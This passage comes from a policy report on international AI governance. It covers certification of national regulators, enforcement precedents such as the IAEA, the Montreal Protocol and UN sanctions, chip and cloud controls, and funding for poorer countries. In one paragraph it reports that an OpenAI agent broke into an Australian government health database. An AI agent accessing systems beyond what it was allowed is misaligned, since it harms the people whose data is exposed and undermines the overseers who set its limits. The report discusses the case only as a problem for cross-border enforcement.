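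Arden's parliament passes a licensing law and sets up a regulator with 30 staff. None of them can test a frontier model, so the regulator asks the international organisation to do this. Auditors read the law, interview the staff and follow several licence applications from beginning to end. They certify Arden, which can now buy chips from other certified countries and sell its software to them.

Two years later Arden takes over the testing itself, but the developer hires away Arden's best specialist. At the next audit, the organisation's auditors find that the regulator licensed a new model without reading the test results, and that a data centre rented 3,000 chips to an unlicensed firm. Arden gets six months to fix both problems. It fines the data centre but does not replace the specialist, and the organisation withdraws Arden's certificate.

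Other certified countries then stop sending chips to Arden and buying the new model. But their hospitals already have copies of it, and switching it off might harm patients. Governments would need a rule for such cases, perhaps letting hospitals keep the software while another country's regulator tests it.

To repair the damage, Arden raises its regulator's salaries and asks the organisation to test the developer's models again. The tests reveal a fault in the new model, and the regulator makes the developer correct it. The auditors return to check how the regulator handled its latest cases, because a promise to improve would be weak evidence. They then restore the certificate. Some buyers may still stay away, as foreign aviation authorities did with Thailand.

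### No agreed standard to audit against

ICAO's auditors can check a national aviation regulator against detailed technical rules developed over decades. No comparable rules exist for AI, and the national institutes completed their first joint guidance on testing only in July 2026. Governments also want different things from regulation. China, for instance, tests for political subversion, which many other governments would not want in a safety standard.

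Auditors could start by asking whether a regulator can demand access to a model, whether someone independent of the developer tested the model, and what happened after a bad test result. Governments can agree on these questions without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. But a regulator could pass such an audit while approving dangerous models, so governments would eventually have to agree on some limits.

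Setting these limits may require knowledge of the newest training methods, and countries with leading developers will not want to share it. Trager and colleagues suggest confidential briefings, like those the IAEA receives from intelligence services. They also say a state could recommend a limit without fully explaining it, though this would be less persuasive.

### The exclusion of military AI

The proposal leaves out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues give three main reasons for starting with civilian AI: private companies lead the field, governments could already regulate parts of it internationally, and arms control is slow and often fails. They also expect civilian rules to make military systems somewhat safer, because armed forces buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers.

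Excluding military AI from the audits would create a large loophole. A government could move a risky project into its defence ministry, or send imported chips to a military data centre. Auditors might not be able to find out which rules applied there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across national AI rules, and that governments often do not publish the rules they use instead. A partial remedy would be to require each certified country to declare how many advanced chips it had transferred to military use, without disclosing what the chips were used for.

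### Conflict with trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements restrict discrimination between trading partners but allow exceptions for safety and national security. If a country challenged an import ban, a WTO panel might ask how important the ban's purpose was, how much the ban contributed to that purpose, how much the ban restricted trade and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a ban that followed an international standard would probably pass if it reduced risk.

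That is plausible for a ban on models themselves. A ban on all goods that use uncertified AI would be much harder to defend. A customs officer could not tell whether a furniture maker had used an uncertified chatbot to design a chair, and keeping the chair out would make nobody safer. Belfield's limit on chip exports avoids this problem but may create a political one. The Chinese-led World Internet Conference describes existing technology controls as a way for some countries to seek strategic advantage, and says they have not effectively stopped AI from spreading.

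A legal defeat might matter less than retaliation. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases, so a country that loses before a panel can stall the case by appealing.

### Failing a powerful state

If the auditors failed the United States, the other members would have to stop importing many of the best AI models. They could also lose access to American chips if Washington retaliated, so most would look for a reason not to act. Trager and colleagues concede that powerful countries have diverging interests in AI, unlike in aviation, and suggest reserving seats on the governing board for countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for countries advanced in nuclear technology. This might persuade those countries to join, but it would also give them influence over their own auditor.

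Automatic trade restrictions would help against a mid-sized country that fails its audit, but they could destroy the scheme if applied to a very large one, because members might repeal their laws to keep trading with it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade of such repeals.

Large countries do sometimes fail. The FAA downgraded Mexico, one of America's largest trading partners, in 2021 and restored its rating in 2023. The United States has itself failed under EU law, which lets companies send personal data freely to a country whose privacy protection the European Commission has approved, a form of jurisdictional certification. The EU's highest court struck down the approvals for the United States in 2015 and 2020 because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Each time, the Commission negotiated a new arrangement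 with Washington, and companies mostly kept sending data in the meantime under other legal rules. The judges could fail a powerful country because they did not answer to the officials who had to deal with it. An AI auditor would need similar independence. It would also need milder penalties than a complete trade ban, so that governments would be willing to apply them.

### What exists in December 2026

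No international body appears to certify national AI regulation, and no group of countries is known to have made trade in AI depend on such a certificate. The closest measure was an American rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into three groups, with different limits on buying advanced chips. The grouping depended more on alliances and security than on how well a country regulated AI, and the US government withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The EU's AI Act makes access to the EU market conditional on safety, but officials check the developer and its model, not the regulator in the developer's country.

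UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a country is to govern AI examines national laws and institutions. It has no pass mark, and a country with weak results loses nothing. Governments that wanted to try certification could begin with a similar review, in which officials from two or three other countries follow a few of the national regulator's cases and publish what they find.

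## Enforcement when a state or company breaks the rules

A published finding that a country has broken the rules changes little unless somebody acts on it. International bodies decide whether a breach has happened, but they can seldom act on it themselves. National governments impose any penalty through their customs offices, bank regulators and courts.

### From a finding to a penalty

The possible responses range from a private conversation to sanctions that every country must apply.

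| Response | Who decides | Who carries it out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The states in the dispute | Their diplomats and experts | The US-Russian commission under New START |
| Public report | The organisation's governing board | Its staff | An IAEA finding of non-compliance |
| Loss of benefits | A vote of the members | The organisation | Syria's loss of its vote in the chemical weapons body |
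| Trade measures | The members, usually in the treaty itself | National customs and licensing offices | The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders |
| Binding sanctions | The UN Security Council | All UN member governments | Sanctions on North Korea and Iran |

Consultation works only if both sides attend. Wasil and colleagues recount that in January 2023 American officials complained that Russia had not met them in New START's consultative commission since October 2021. Withdrawing benefits puts pressure only on a state that values them. In April 2021, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, but Syria continued to withhold information about its chemical weapons until rebels overthrew its government in December 2024.

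*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* sets out the fixed order in which the IAEA takes these steps. The director general passes the inspectors' evidence to the agency's 35-member board of governments, which decides whether the evidence shows non-compliance. If it does, the board tells the state to correct the problem and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

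The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has wide discretion because the agency has no established definition of non-compliance (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. The board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. It would be better for an AI inspectorate to agree on a definition before its first case, when governments don't yet know which of them the definition will hurt.

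### North Korea and Iran at the Security Council

| Date | Decision | For–against–abstaining | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1993 | IAEA board reports North Korea | 28–2–4 | A Council resolution |
| 11 May 1993 | Council asks North Korea to comply | 13–0–2 | No penalty |
| 12 February 2003 | IAEA board reports North Korea again | 31–0–2 | No Council resolution for three years |
| 14 October 2006 | Council sanctions North Korea | 15–0–0 | More nuclear tests |
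| 4 February 2006 | IAEA board reports Iran | 27–3–5 | Council demands, then sanctions |
| 23 December 2006 | Council sanctions Iran | 15–0–0 | Further sanctions, then a deal in 2015 |
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA board again finds Iran in non-compliance | 19–3–11 | Israel attacks the next day |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA board reports Iran again | 23–3–8 | Inspectors still lack access in November |

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after inspectors asked to visit two sites where they suspected it was hiding evidence about its plutonium. The IAEA reported that it could no longer verify that nuclear material had stayed in civilian use. China, North Korea's ally, voted against the IAEA board's finding. China and Pakistan then abstained on a UN Security Council (1993) resolution that only urged North Korea to comply.

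The United States instead negotiated directly with North Korea, which froze its reactor in 1994 in return for fuel oil and a promise of new power stations. That deal collapsed in 2002, and the Council imposed its first sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the first finding. North Korea has since tested five more. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked sanctions violations, which showed that a veto can stop monitoring even while sanctions stay in force.

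The Council moved faster on Iran, which had less protection. It imposed sanctions within eleven months of the referral and tightened them until 2010. Separate American and European restrictions on Iranian oil and banks did at least as much damage. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and wider inspections in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran gradually stopped complying.

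When the UN Security Council endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, it also created a way to restore sanctions that no veto could block. Any country in the deal could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China said the move had no legal force. Because governments apply sanctions themselves, enforcement has a large gap when two large economies refuse to take part.

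Britain, France, Germany and the United States sponsored the September 2026 referral of Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran replied that it had shut inspectors out because Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. The IAEA rejects the bombing as a legal excuse for this, according to *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) by FDD, an American think tank that favours more pressure on Iran. FDD did not expect Russia or China, which had voted against the referral, to support new penalties in the Council.

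### What the veto implies for AI

An AI inspectorate modeled on the IAEA could refer a breach by the United States or China to the UN Security Council, but the accused country could veto any penalty. Since 2022, the General Assembly has met to debate every veto, which causes some embarrassment but imposes no penalty. The Iran nuclear deal avoided the veto by restoring sanctions automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar procedure for AI would require both countries to give up their veto over penalties in advance. They might agree only if each feared the other's cheating more than it valued its own freedom to cheat.

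The Council could still act against other countries, and against private groups. In 2004, in resolution 1540, it ordered every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. All fifteen members voted for it, presumably because none of them wanted such groups to have the weapons. A similar resolution could order states to criminalize using AI to develop a biological weapon. According to Xinhua, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a ban on that use to the Council in September 2026, as an example of a narrow agreement that all countries could support. Such a ban would do little about developers losing control of a model.

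The UN Security Council has interpreted a "threat to the peace" broadly enough to include the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, so a dangerous AI system could probably qualify too. But New York University's Center on International Cooperation argues in *Aware but Unwired* that nobody has worked out how AI affects what counts as such a threat. It also notes that the Council was built to deal with identifiable culprits, and it may be unclear who is responsible for an attack that uses AI.

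### What the Council has done about AI

The UN Security Council has discussed AI increasingly often since 2023 but has imposed no duties related to it. Debates are easier to arrange than sanctions because a permanent member can veto sanctions but not procedural decisions, such as adding an item to the agenda.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | First formal meeting on AI, called by Britain |
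| October 2024 | Statement promising to consider scientific advances more systematically |
| December 2024 | Second formal meeting, called by the United States |
| September 2025 | Open debate, called by South Korea |
| December 2025 | Joint statement by Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece |
| 23 September 2026 | First meeting on the safety of frontier AI, called by France |
| 18 November 2026 | First session of an informal expert group on technology |
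| 24 November 2026 | Open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change |

The entries up to 2024 come from Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), which adds that members disagreed about whether the Council should deal with AI at all. Some wanted it to anticipate threats, while others preferred to leave AI to the General Assembly and specialised forums. The four-country statement avoided the argument by taking no position on AI governance, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

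At the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026, France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The French foreign minister asked governments to write common rules within the UN. Russia's representative replied that states should set controls on AI at national level (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). The American delegate warned against any drift towards global governance. With three permanent members in such disagreement, even a mild resolution would be difficult to pass.

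The November debate was broader, covering drones, disinformation and AI in targeting. Guterres told the Council that the companies that build AI must be held accountable, as companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy are, according to Xinhua. A week earlier in Geneva, about 100 countries had failed to start negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). The new expert group may be more useful than the speeches, since the Council has had no regular source of technical advice on AI.

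### Trade bans and help under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol uses trade restrictions that do not depend on the Security Council. From 1990 its members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans, from countries outside the treaty. From 1993 they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries. They later extended the import ban to listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Countries outside the treaty could be exempted if they proved they were meeting its limits.

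A ban like this gets stronger as more countries join. Suppose a country would save $10 million a year by staying out, but would lose $1 million in sales for each trading partner that joined. It would stay out if five partners had joined, but would be better off joining once eleven had, and its joining would make staying out more costly for the next country. South Korea, whose exporters of electrical goods had a lot to lose, joined in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had joined.

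Governments also considered banning products that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell which products to stop. Customs officers would have the same problem with goods designed using uncertified AI.

A member that breaks the protocol first has to explain itself to a committee of ten governments. Another member, the treaty's secretariat or the government itself can raise the case. The committee tries to settle the matter amicably, usually through a plan with deadlines. All the members then decide whether to offer technical and financial help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights, which can include the right to trade in the chemicals. A dedicated fund pays for much of the help to developing countries.

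Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other members of the Montreal Protocol offered help on condition that Russia supplied data, and they restricted its CFC exports over its objections. With foreign money, Russia stopped making CFCs by the end of 2000.

Help is the right response when a government wants to comply with the rules but cannot. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that most treaty violations happen this way, because rules are unclear or administration is weak. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states comply so readily because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway, and that demanding treaties need penalties. With AI, a small country's regulator might miss an unsafe data centre because it has no engineers, while a government racing a rival to build the best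 model might break the rules deliberately.

The protocol also had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so they could profit from the ban. Violations also show up in the air, whereas no instrument outside a data centre can measure a secret training run as directly. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

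### Whether treaties achieve their aims

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), which found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 with the better methods. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments intended, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not.

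Hoffman and colleagues then compared the features of treaties and found that enforcement provisions were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results outside trade and finance. The treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slow legal processes. That last finding gives some support to forums such as the Global Dialogue, although the treaties in these studies, unlike the Dialogue, stated firm duties.

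The conclusion that enforcement provisions make treaties more effective is less certain than it seems, because treaties do not receive these provisions at random. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply. A treaty with penalties would then look effective because of which countries joined, and adding penalties to a different treaty might keep countries from joining.

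Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can also hide its effect. Taiwan could not join the Montreal Protocol, but it cut its use of CFCs to protect its exports. A study comparing Taiwan with members would find little difference, which might suggest that the protocol had done nothing. Security treaties are hard to judge because a treaty meant to prevent a rare catastrophe may work for decades without producing a measurable effect, whereas lower tariffs show up in trade figures within a few years.

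Despite these weaknesses, the study is a reason to doubt that an AI treaty consisting of promises and reports would work. Its results better support an agreement that regulates trade in chips or models and states what happens to a member that breaks it.

### Chips, cloud services, markets and courts

Governments already have several ways to put pressure on a state or company over AI.

| Means of pressure | Who controls it | How the target can avoid it |
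|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | The United States, with the few other countries that make chips and chipmaking tools | Stockpiles, smuggling, weaker chips, domestic production |
| Cloud access | Governments of countries with large data centres | A provider in another country |
| Market access | Any government, though only large markets have much influence | Leaving the market, or releasing the model for download |
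| Liability | National courts | Having no assets in the country |

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule also covers many chips made abroad with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands, which produce essential chipmaking machines, added their own restrictions in 2023. Such controls slow a country's AI development but do not stop it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it said rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Gomes cites this as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent the development of highly capable models.

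Export controls also serve purposes other than enforcing safety rules. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its restricted chips to China if the US government got 25 per cent of the revenue. For the threat of losing chips to deter a country from breaking a safety rule, the country would have to believe that Washington would not trade the penalty away. It would also have to believe that it could get the chips back by complying, which controls meant to hold back a rival do not allow.

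Cutting off cloud access works faster than restricting chip exports, because a government cannot recall chips it has already let a company export, but it can order a cloud provider to close an account the same day. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 of the cloud regions with such processors and the rest of the world had 52, so a customer shut out by one of those two countries could often turn to the other.

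Almost any government can restrict its own market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding age checks and explaining how it used personal data. The authority took similar action against DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model and run it on their computers.

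Courts act after the harm is done, but unlike sanctions, they can compensate victims. A new EU directive on defective products covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. Gomes adds that companies can be liable if they modify somebody else's model and put it into use.

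When a developer loses a case in a country where it has no property, the judgment may have to be enforced abroad. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that award damages to a victim, but they generally refuse to collect a foreign government's fines. A regulator in Kenya or Brazil could therefore fine an American developer and never collect the money, unless the company wanted to keep doing business there.

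### Reaching a company through its home state

International law does not normally treat a private company's actions as those of its government. A treaty can close this gap by requiring each government to control its own companies. For example, the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires each member to make it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials, and members review one another's records of prosecutions.

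Reviews can embarrass a government that protects an important company. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, citing national security. The other members criticised the decision and Britain's outdated bribery law, and Parliament passed a much stricter one in 2010. But Britain never reopened the Saudi investigation, and a government would have at least as strong a motive to protect a leading AI developer.

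On the day of the Council's September 2026 meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australian police or regulators could investigate under Australian law, but they would probably need American help to get records and question staff in the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters. No AI treaty obliges the US government to pursue OpenAI.

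Under an agreement like the bribery convention, the United States would have to make it an offence for a developer to let its agents break into other people's systems. It would also have to investigate the Australian case and explain the result to the other members. It has the means to act against developers, since it used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models. If the United States chose not to act, Australia could still restrict OpenAI's products in its own market of about 28 million people.

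## Funding and access for countries without frontier AI

Most countries have no frontier developer to inspect or punish. An oversight regime would still ask them to report incidents, keep track of chips and pay for a regulator. They would get safer models whether or not they joined, so a finance minister short of money for hospitals has little reason to pay for that work unless the country gets something else in return. Governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultation before the Global Dialogue. In September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, and equitable access was one of their main concerns, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

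### What a regime could offer

| Offer | What a country could do with it | Whether the provider can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Train small models and run tests | Yes, at once |
| Chips of its own | The same, without relying on a foreign provider | Hardly ever |
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Put strong AI into clinics, schools and ministries | Yes, at once |
| A model to download | Adapt it to local languages | No |
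| Training | Build, test and regulate AI | No, though trained people may emigrate |
| A say in the rules | Change what the regime demands | Only by changing the regime |
| Help with a regulator | Investigate incidents and complaints | The money can stop, but skills remain |

Helping a country with its AI regulator improves other countries' safety more than other kinds of help do, and poor countries have a severe shortage of the skills regulators need. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). There are only about three times as many high-income countries as low-income ones, which explains little of the gap.

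Some requests would cost donors nothing. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants governments to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency and said this "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados is too small a market to insist on this by itself, but an international regime could require it of every developer.

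### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and the banned chemicals were cheap. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to help developing countries comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of obeying the treaty. Suppose a factory has to spend $1 million on equipment for a new coolant and $200,000 more on the coolant itself, but saves $100,000 on electricity. The fund could pay up to $1.1 million. It would not pay for a bigger factory that the owner wanted anyway.

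Richer members pay for the fund according to the UN's scale of contributions, which takes account of national income. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund, and if they have to vote, a decision needs a majority of each group as well as two-thirds overall. Under the treaty, a developing country that does not get the promised help can report that it cannot comply for lack of money. The other members may not then start compliance proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the case.

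Donors largely kept this promise, paying more than $4 billion of the roughly $4.7 billion they had agreed to contribute for 1991 to 2023. Russia was among those that fell behind. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, the largest so far. Developing countries had ended almost all use of CFCs by 2010, as the treaty required, though the fund was not the only reason, because the trade bans also pushed them to comply.

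An AI fund that paid only for what the oversight regime requires would cover a regulator's salaries, a testing laboratory and an incident office. It would not pay for a national data centre, though many governments would rather have one.

### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. In return, Article IV provided for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses. All members, including the nuclear powers, also agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

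The promise of civilian help has been only partly kept. The IAEA helps about 150 countries and territories with work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and pest control. In the early 2020s it asked members for around €90 million a year for this work, and they usually paid most of it. That is about €600,000 per country, which is useful to a cancer clinic but far too little for a power station. Africa has only one working nuclear power station, in South Africa, largely because reactors are expensive and need a strong electricity grid.

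Supplier countries also restricted the most sensitive technology, especially for enriching uranium. In 2008, after India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, they exempted it from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that lacked full safeguards. India had never joined the treaty, yet it got much of the trade that members had been promised for giving up weapons.

The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has given up its weapons. Even so, only North Korea has announced that it was leaving the treaty. Most members probably stay less for help with civilian nuclear technology than to keep their neighbours from getting the bomb. AI oversight could not rely on that motive as much, because most governments want more AI.

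A fuel reserve, added later to the nuclear system, may be a better model for AI. In 2019 the IAEA stocked a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, using about $150 million from donors. A country that loses its supplier for political reasons can buy from the reserve, so it has less need to enrich uranium itself. A similar guarantee for AI would let countries keep using a model on foreign servers as long as they followed the rules. They have no such guarantee today. After the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, some people in India called for the country to develop its own AI faster.

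### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The UN's Advisory Body recommended a global fund in 2024, and governments asked Guterres to suggest voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity. His reply, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025), proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion.

Guterres divided countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI to those that develop leading models. The fund would concentrate on the bottom tier and spend two to four years giving a first group of countries basic computing power, data, trained staff, models they could reuse and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacked one. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would sit on the steering committee, and independent experts would assess proposals.

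Guterres suggested several possible sources of money, including donations from large technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion in transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. He cited an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But in France, which has raised much of that money, the charge is a tax that airlines must collect, while a technology company could stop donating at any time.

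He also suggested bonds, which have worked for vaccines. Donor governments made binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and investors bought bonds backed by those pledges, so the vaccine alliance Gavi could spend the money early. Donors still have to pay in the end.

The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page marks the request for financing options as completed because Guterres submitted his report. In February 2026 he was still asking for the money, with a target of $3 billion (Daily Tribune (2026)). At a press conference on 23 November he again called the fund "proposed". He said the General Assembly had proposed it, but Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026) found that he had proposed it to the Assembly himself. That matters because an Assembly decision would show that governments had agreed to the idea.

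| Scheme | Amount agreed or sought | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund, 1991–2023 | About $4.7 billion | More than $4 billion |
| IAEA technical cooperation | Around €90 million a year | Most of it in most years |
| Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion | No known pledges or payments |
| African AI fund, announced in 2025 | $60 billion | No known total |
| Regional pools of processors | No known figure | No known payments |

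The African fund comes from a summit resolution. Guterres warned that several recent announcements included no source of funding. He calculated that even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from recent schemes.

As designed, Guterres's fund would require recipients to meet targets for building AI capacity, but they would not have to report incidents or register chips in return for the money. If governments wanted the fund to support oversight, they could make part of each grant depend on such duties, as the Multilateral Fund does with limits on chemicals.

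### Shared regional pools of processors

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 participants, according to Xinhua. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, Xinhua also reported. The summit's call to action, which was not a negotiated agreement, asked for more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity. Nobody appears to have named a site, an operator or a budget for the pools.

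Sharing chips makes sense for small countries, which could not make full use of many chips on their own. At $30,000 each, 1,000 chips would cost $30 million, or $2 million for each of 15 countries, excluding buildings, power and staff. But the government hosting the chips could favour its own users or cut off a neighbour during a dispute, so each country would need a guaranteed share of computing time.

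The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a far more ambitious pool, in which countries other than the United States and China would combine their computing power to build competitive frontier models. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries outside those two. The project would give its members bargaining power but also create another frontier developer to oversee.

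### Whether wider access spreads the danger

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving help with civilian nuclear technology were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Helping countries with AI could likewise spread the abilities that inspectors are meant to control.

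The danger a fund would add depends on how it distributed the chips. If Guterres's fund raised $3 billion and spent it all on chips at $30,000 each, it could buy 100,000. The times below are based on the same chip speed as the inspection estimates.

| How the fund distributes 100,000 chips | Chips in each place | Time for a training run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 100,000 | 29 days |
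| Five regional pools | 20,000 | 145 days |
| 92 vulnerable countries | About 1,090 | Over seven years |

These figures overstate the danger because much of the money would go on buildings, power and training. Even so, a large regional pool could support a frontier training run. If the pool's operator limited each project to 500 chips at a time, such a run would take almost 16 years. But adapting an existing model with 1 per cent as much computation would take only about 58 days under the same limit, so the operator would also need to know who its users were and what they were doing.

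Excluding countries from the benefits of an oversight regime is risky, because they then have nothing to lose by ignoring it. They could attract developers that want to avoid inspection, or let smuggled chips pass through their ports. They could also seek help elsewhere, such as from the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has proposed. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had seldom gone on to build nuclear weapons. He argued that such programmes attract scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

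The two nuclear studies measured different things, and neither settles what would happen with AI. Miller's argument works for AI only if the provider can withdraw what it gives. A provider can withdraw computing time and access to hosted models, but not models that have already been downloaded. But poorer countries have good reason to want their own chips, because a foreign government could not switch them off. A shared pool could be a compromise if its members had to agree before cutting anyone off.

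The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* proposes an international body, founded with help from the G7, to record who controls computing power and who can use it. The body might later lead to an organisation that keeps dangerous amounts of computing power from malicious or careless users. The body would be open to all countries, but poorer ones might still see it as a new version of the nuclear suppliers' restrictions unless they had a real share in its decisions.

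### How the UN pays for its own AI work

The UN would struggle to run a large fund with its current staff. The General Assembly told the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to rely on existing resources and voluntary contributions. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which supports both, has only a handful of secure posts and depends heavily on donors, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part*.

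The UN's resources are shrinking. Member states owed its regular budget a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and the United States owed most of it. The General Assembly approved $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7 per cent less than the year before, and the UN cut roughly 2,900 posts. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". To take on a new AI task, the UN therefore has to move staff from other work or find a donor.

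Donors have paid for several parts of the UN's AI work. The Digital Cooperation Fund (2026) supported the process that led the Assembly to create the Panel and the Dialogue. Gill, who heads the UN's digital office, chairs the fund's steering committee. Spain, one of the Panel's donors, also supported the UN's AI governance laboratory in Valencia.

A scientific body can function on voluntary funding. The IPCC also depends on it, and when the United States stopped paying in 2017, other governments gave more. But the IPCC's money comes mainly from governments, while the richest potential donors to AI work include companies that the UN might criticise. The UN could reduce the risk of donors influencing its work by refusing money tied to a particular finding.

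### Research on the Global Majority

Money alone would not give poorer countries a say in the rules. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) study economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. They find that weak schools, expensive computing and the emigration of skilled people reinforce one another. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries are online. Countries with few researchers have little influence over technical standards, and many use systems and rules designed elsewhere.

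Okolo and Raji report concerns that countries which copy the EU's AI Act may get rules that do not fit their economies and that their regulators cannot enforce. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy takes its own approach, treating environmental damage and the loss of African knowledge and culture as major risks, partly because foreign companies have already polluted parts of the continent through mining and oil production. About 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, but most of these were not binding.

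The term "Global Majority" covers very different countries. Okolo and Raji seem to include China, which holds about 70 per cent of the world's AI patents, alongside countries where most people have no internet connection. A fund that used the category would still have to decide which countries qualified. Guterres's tiers are more practical for this because they are based on what a country can already do.

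More countries without frontier AI now attend international discussions on AI. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in one before. Attending does not in itself give these countries influence, but they also have evidence that developers lack. The day before the summit, the Scientific Panel published a brief recommending that countries test AI in their own languages, because this can reveal failures and dangers that tests in English miss.

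## Complete institutional designs compared

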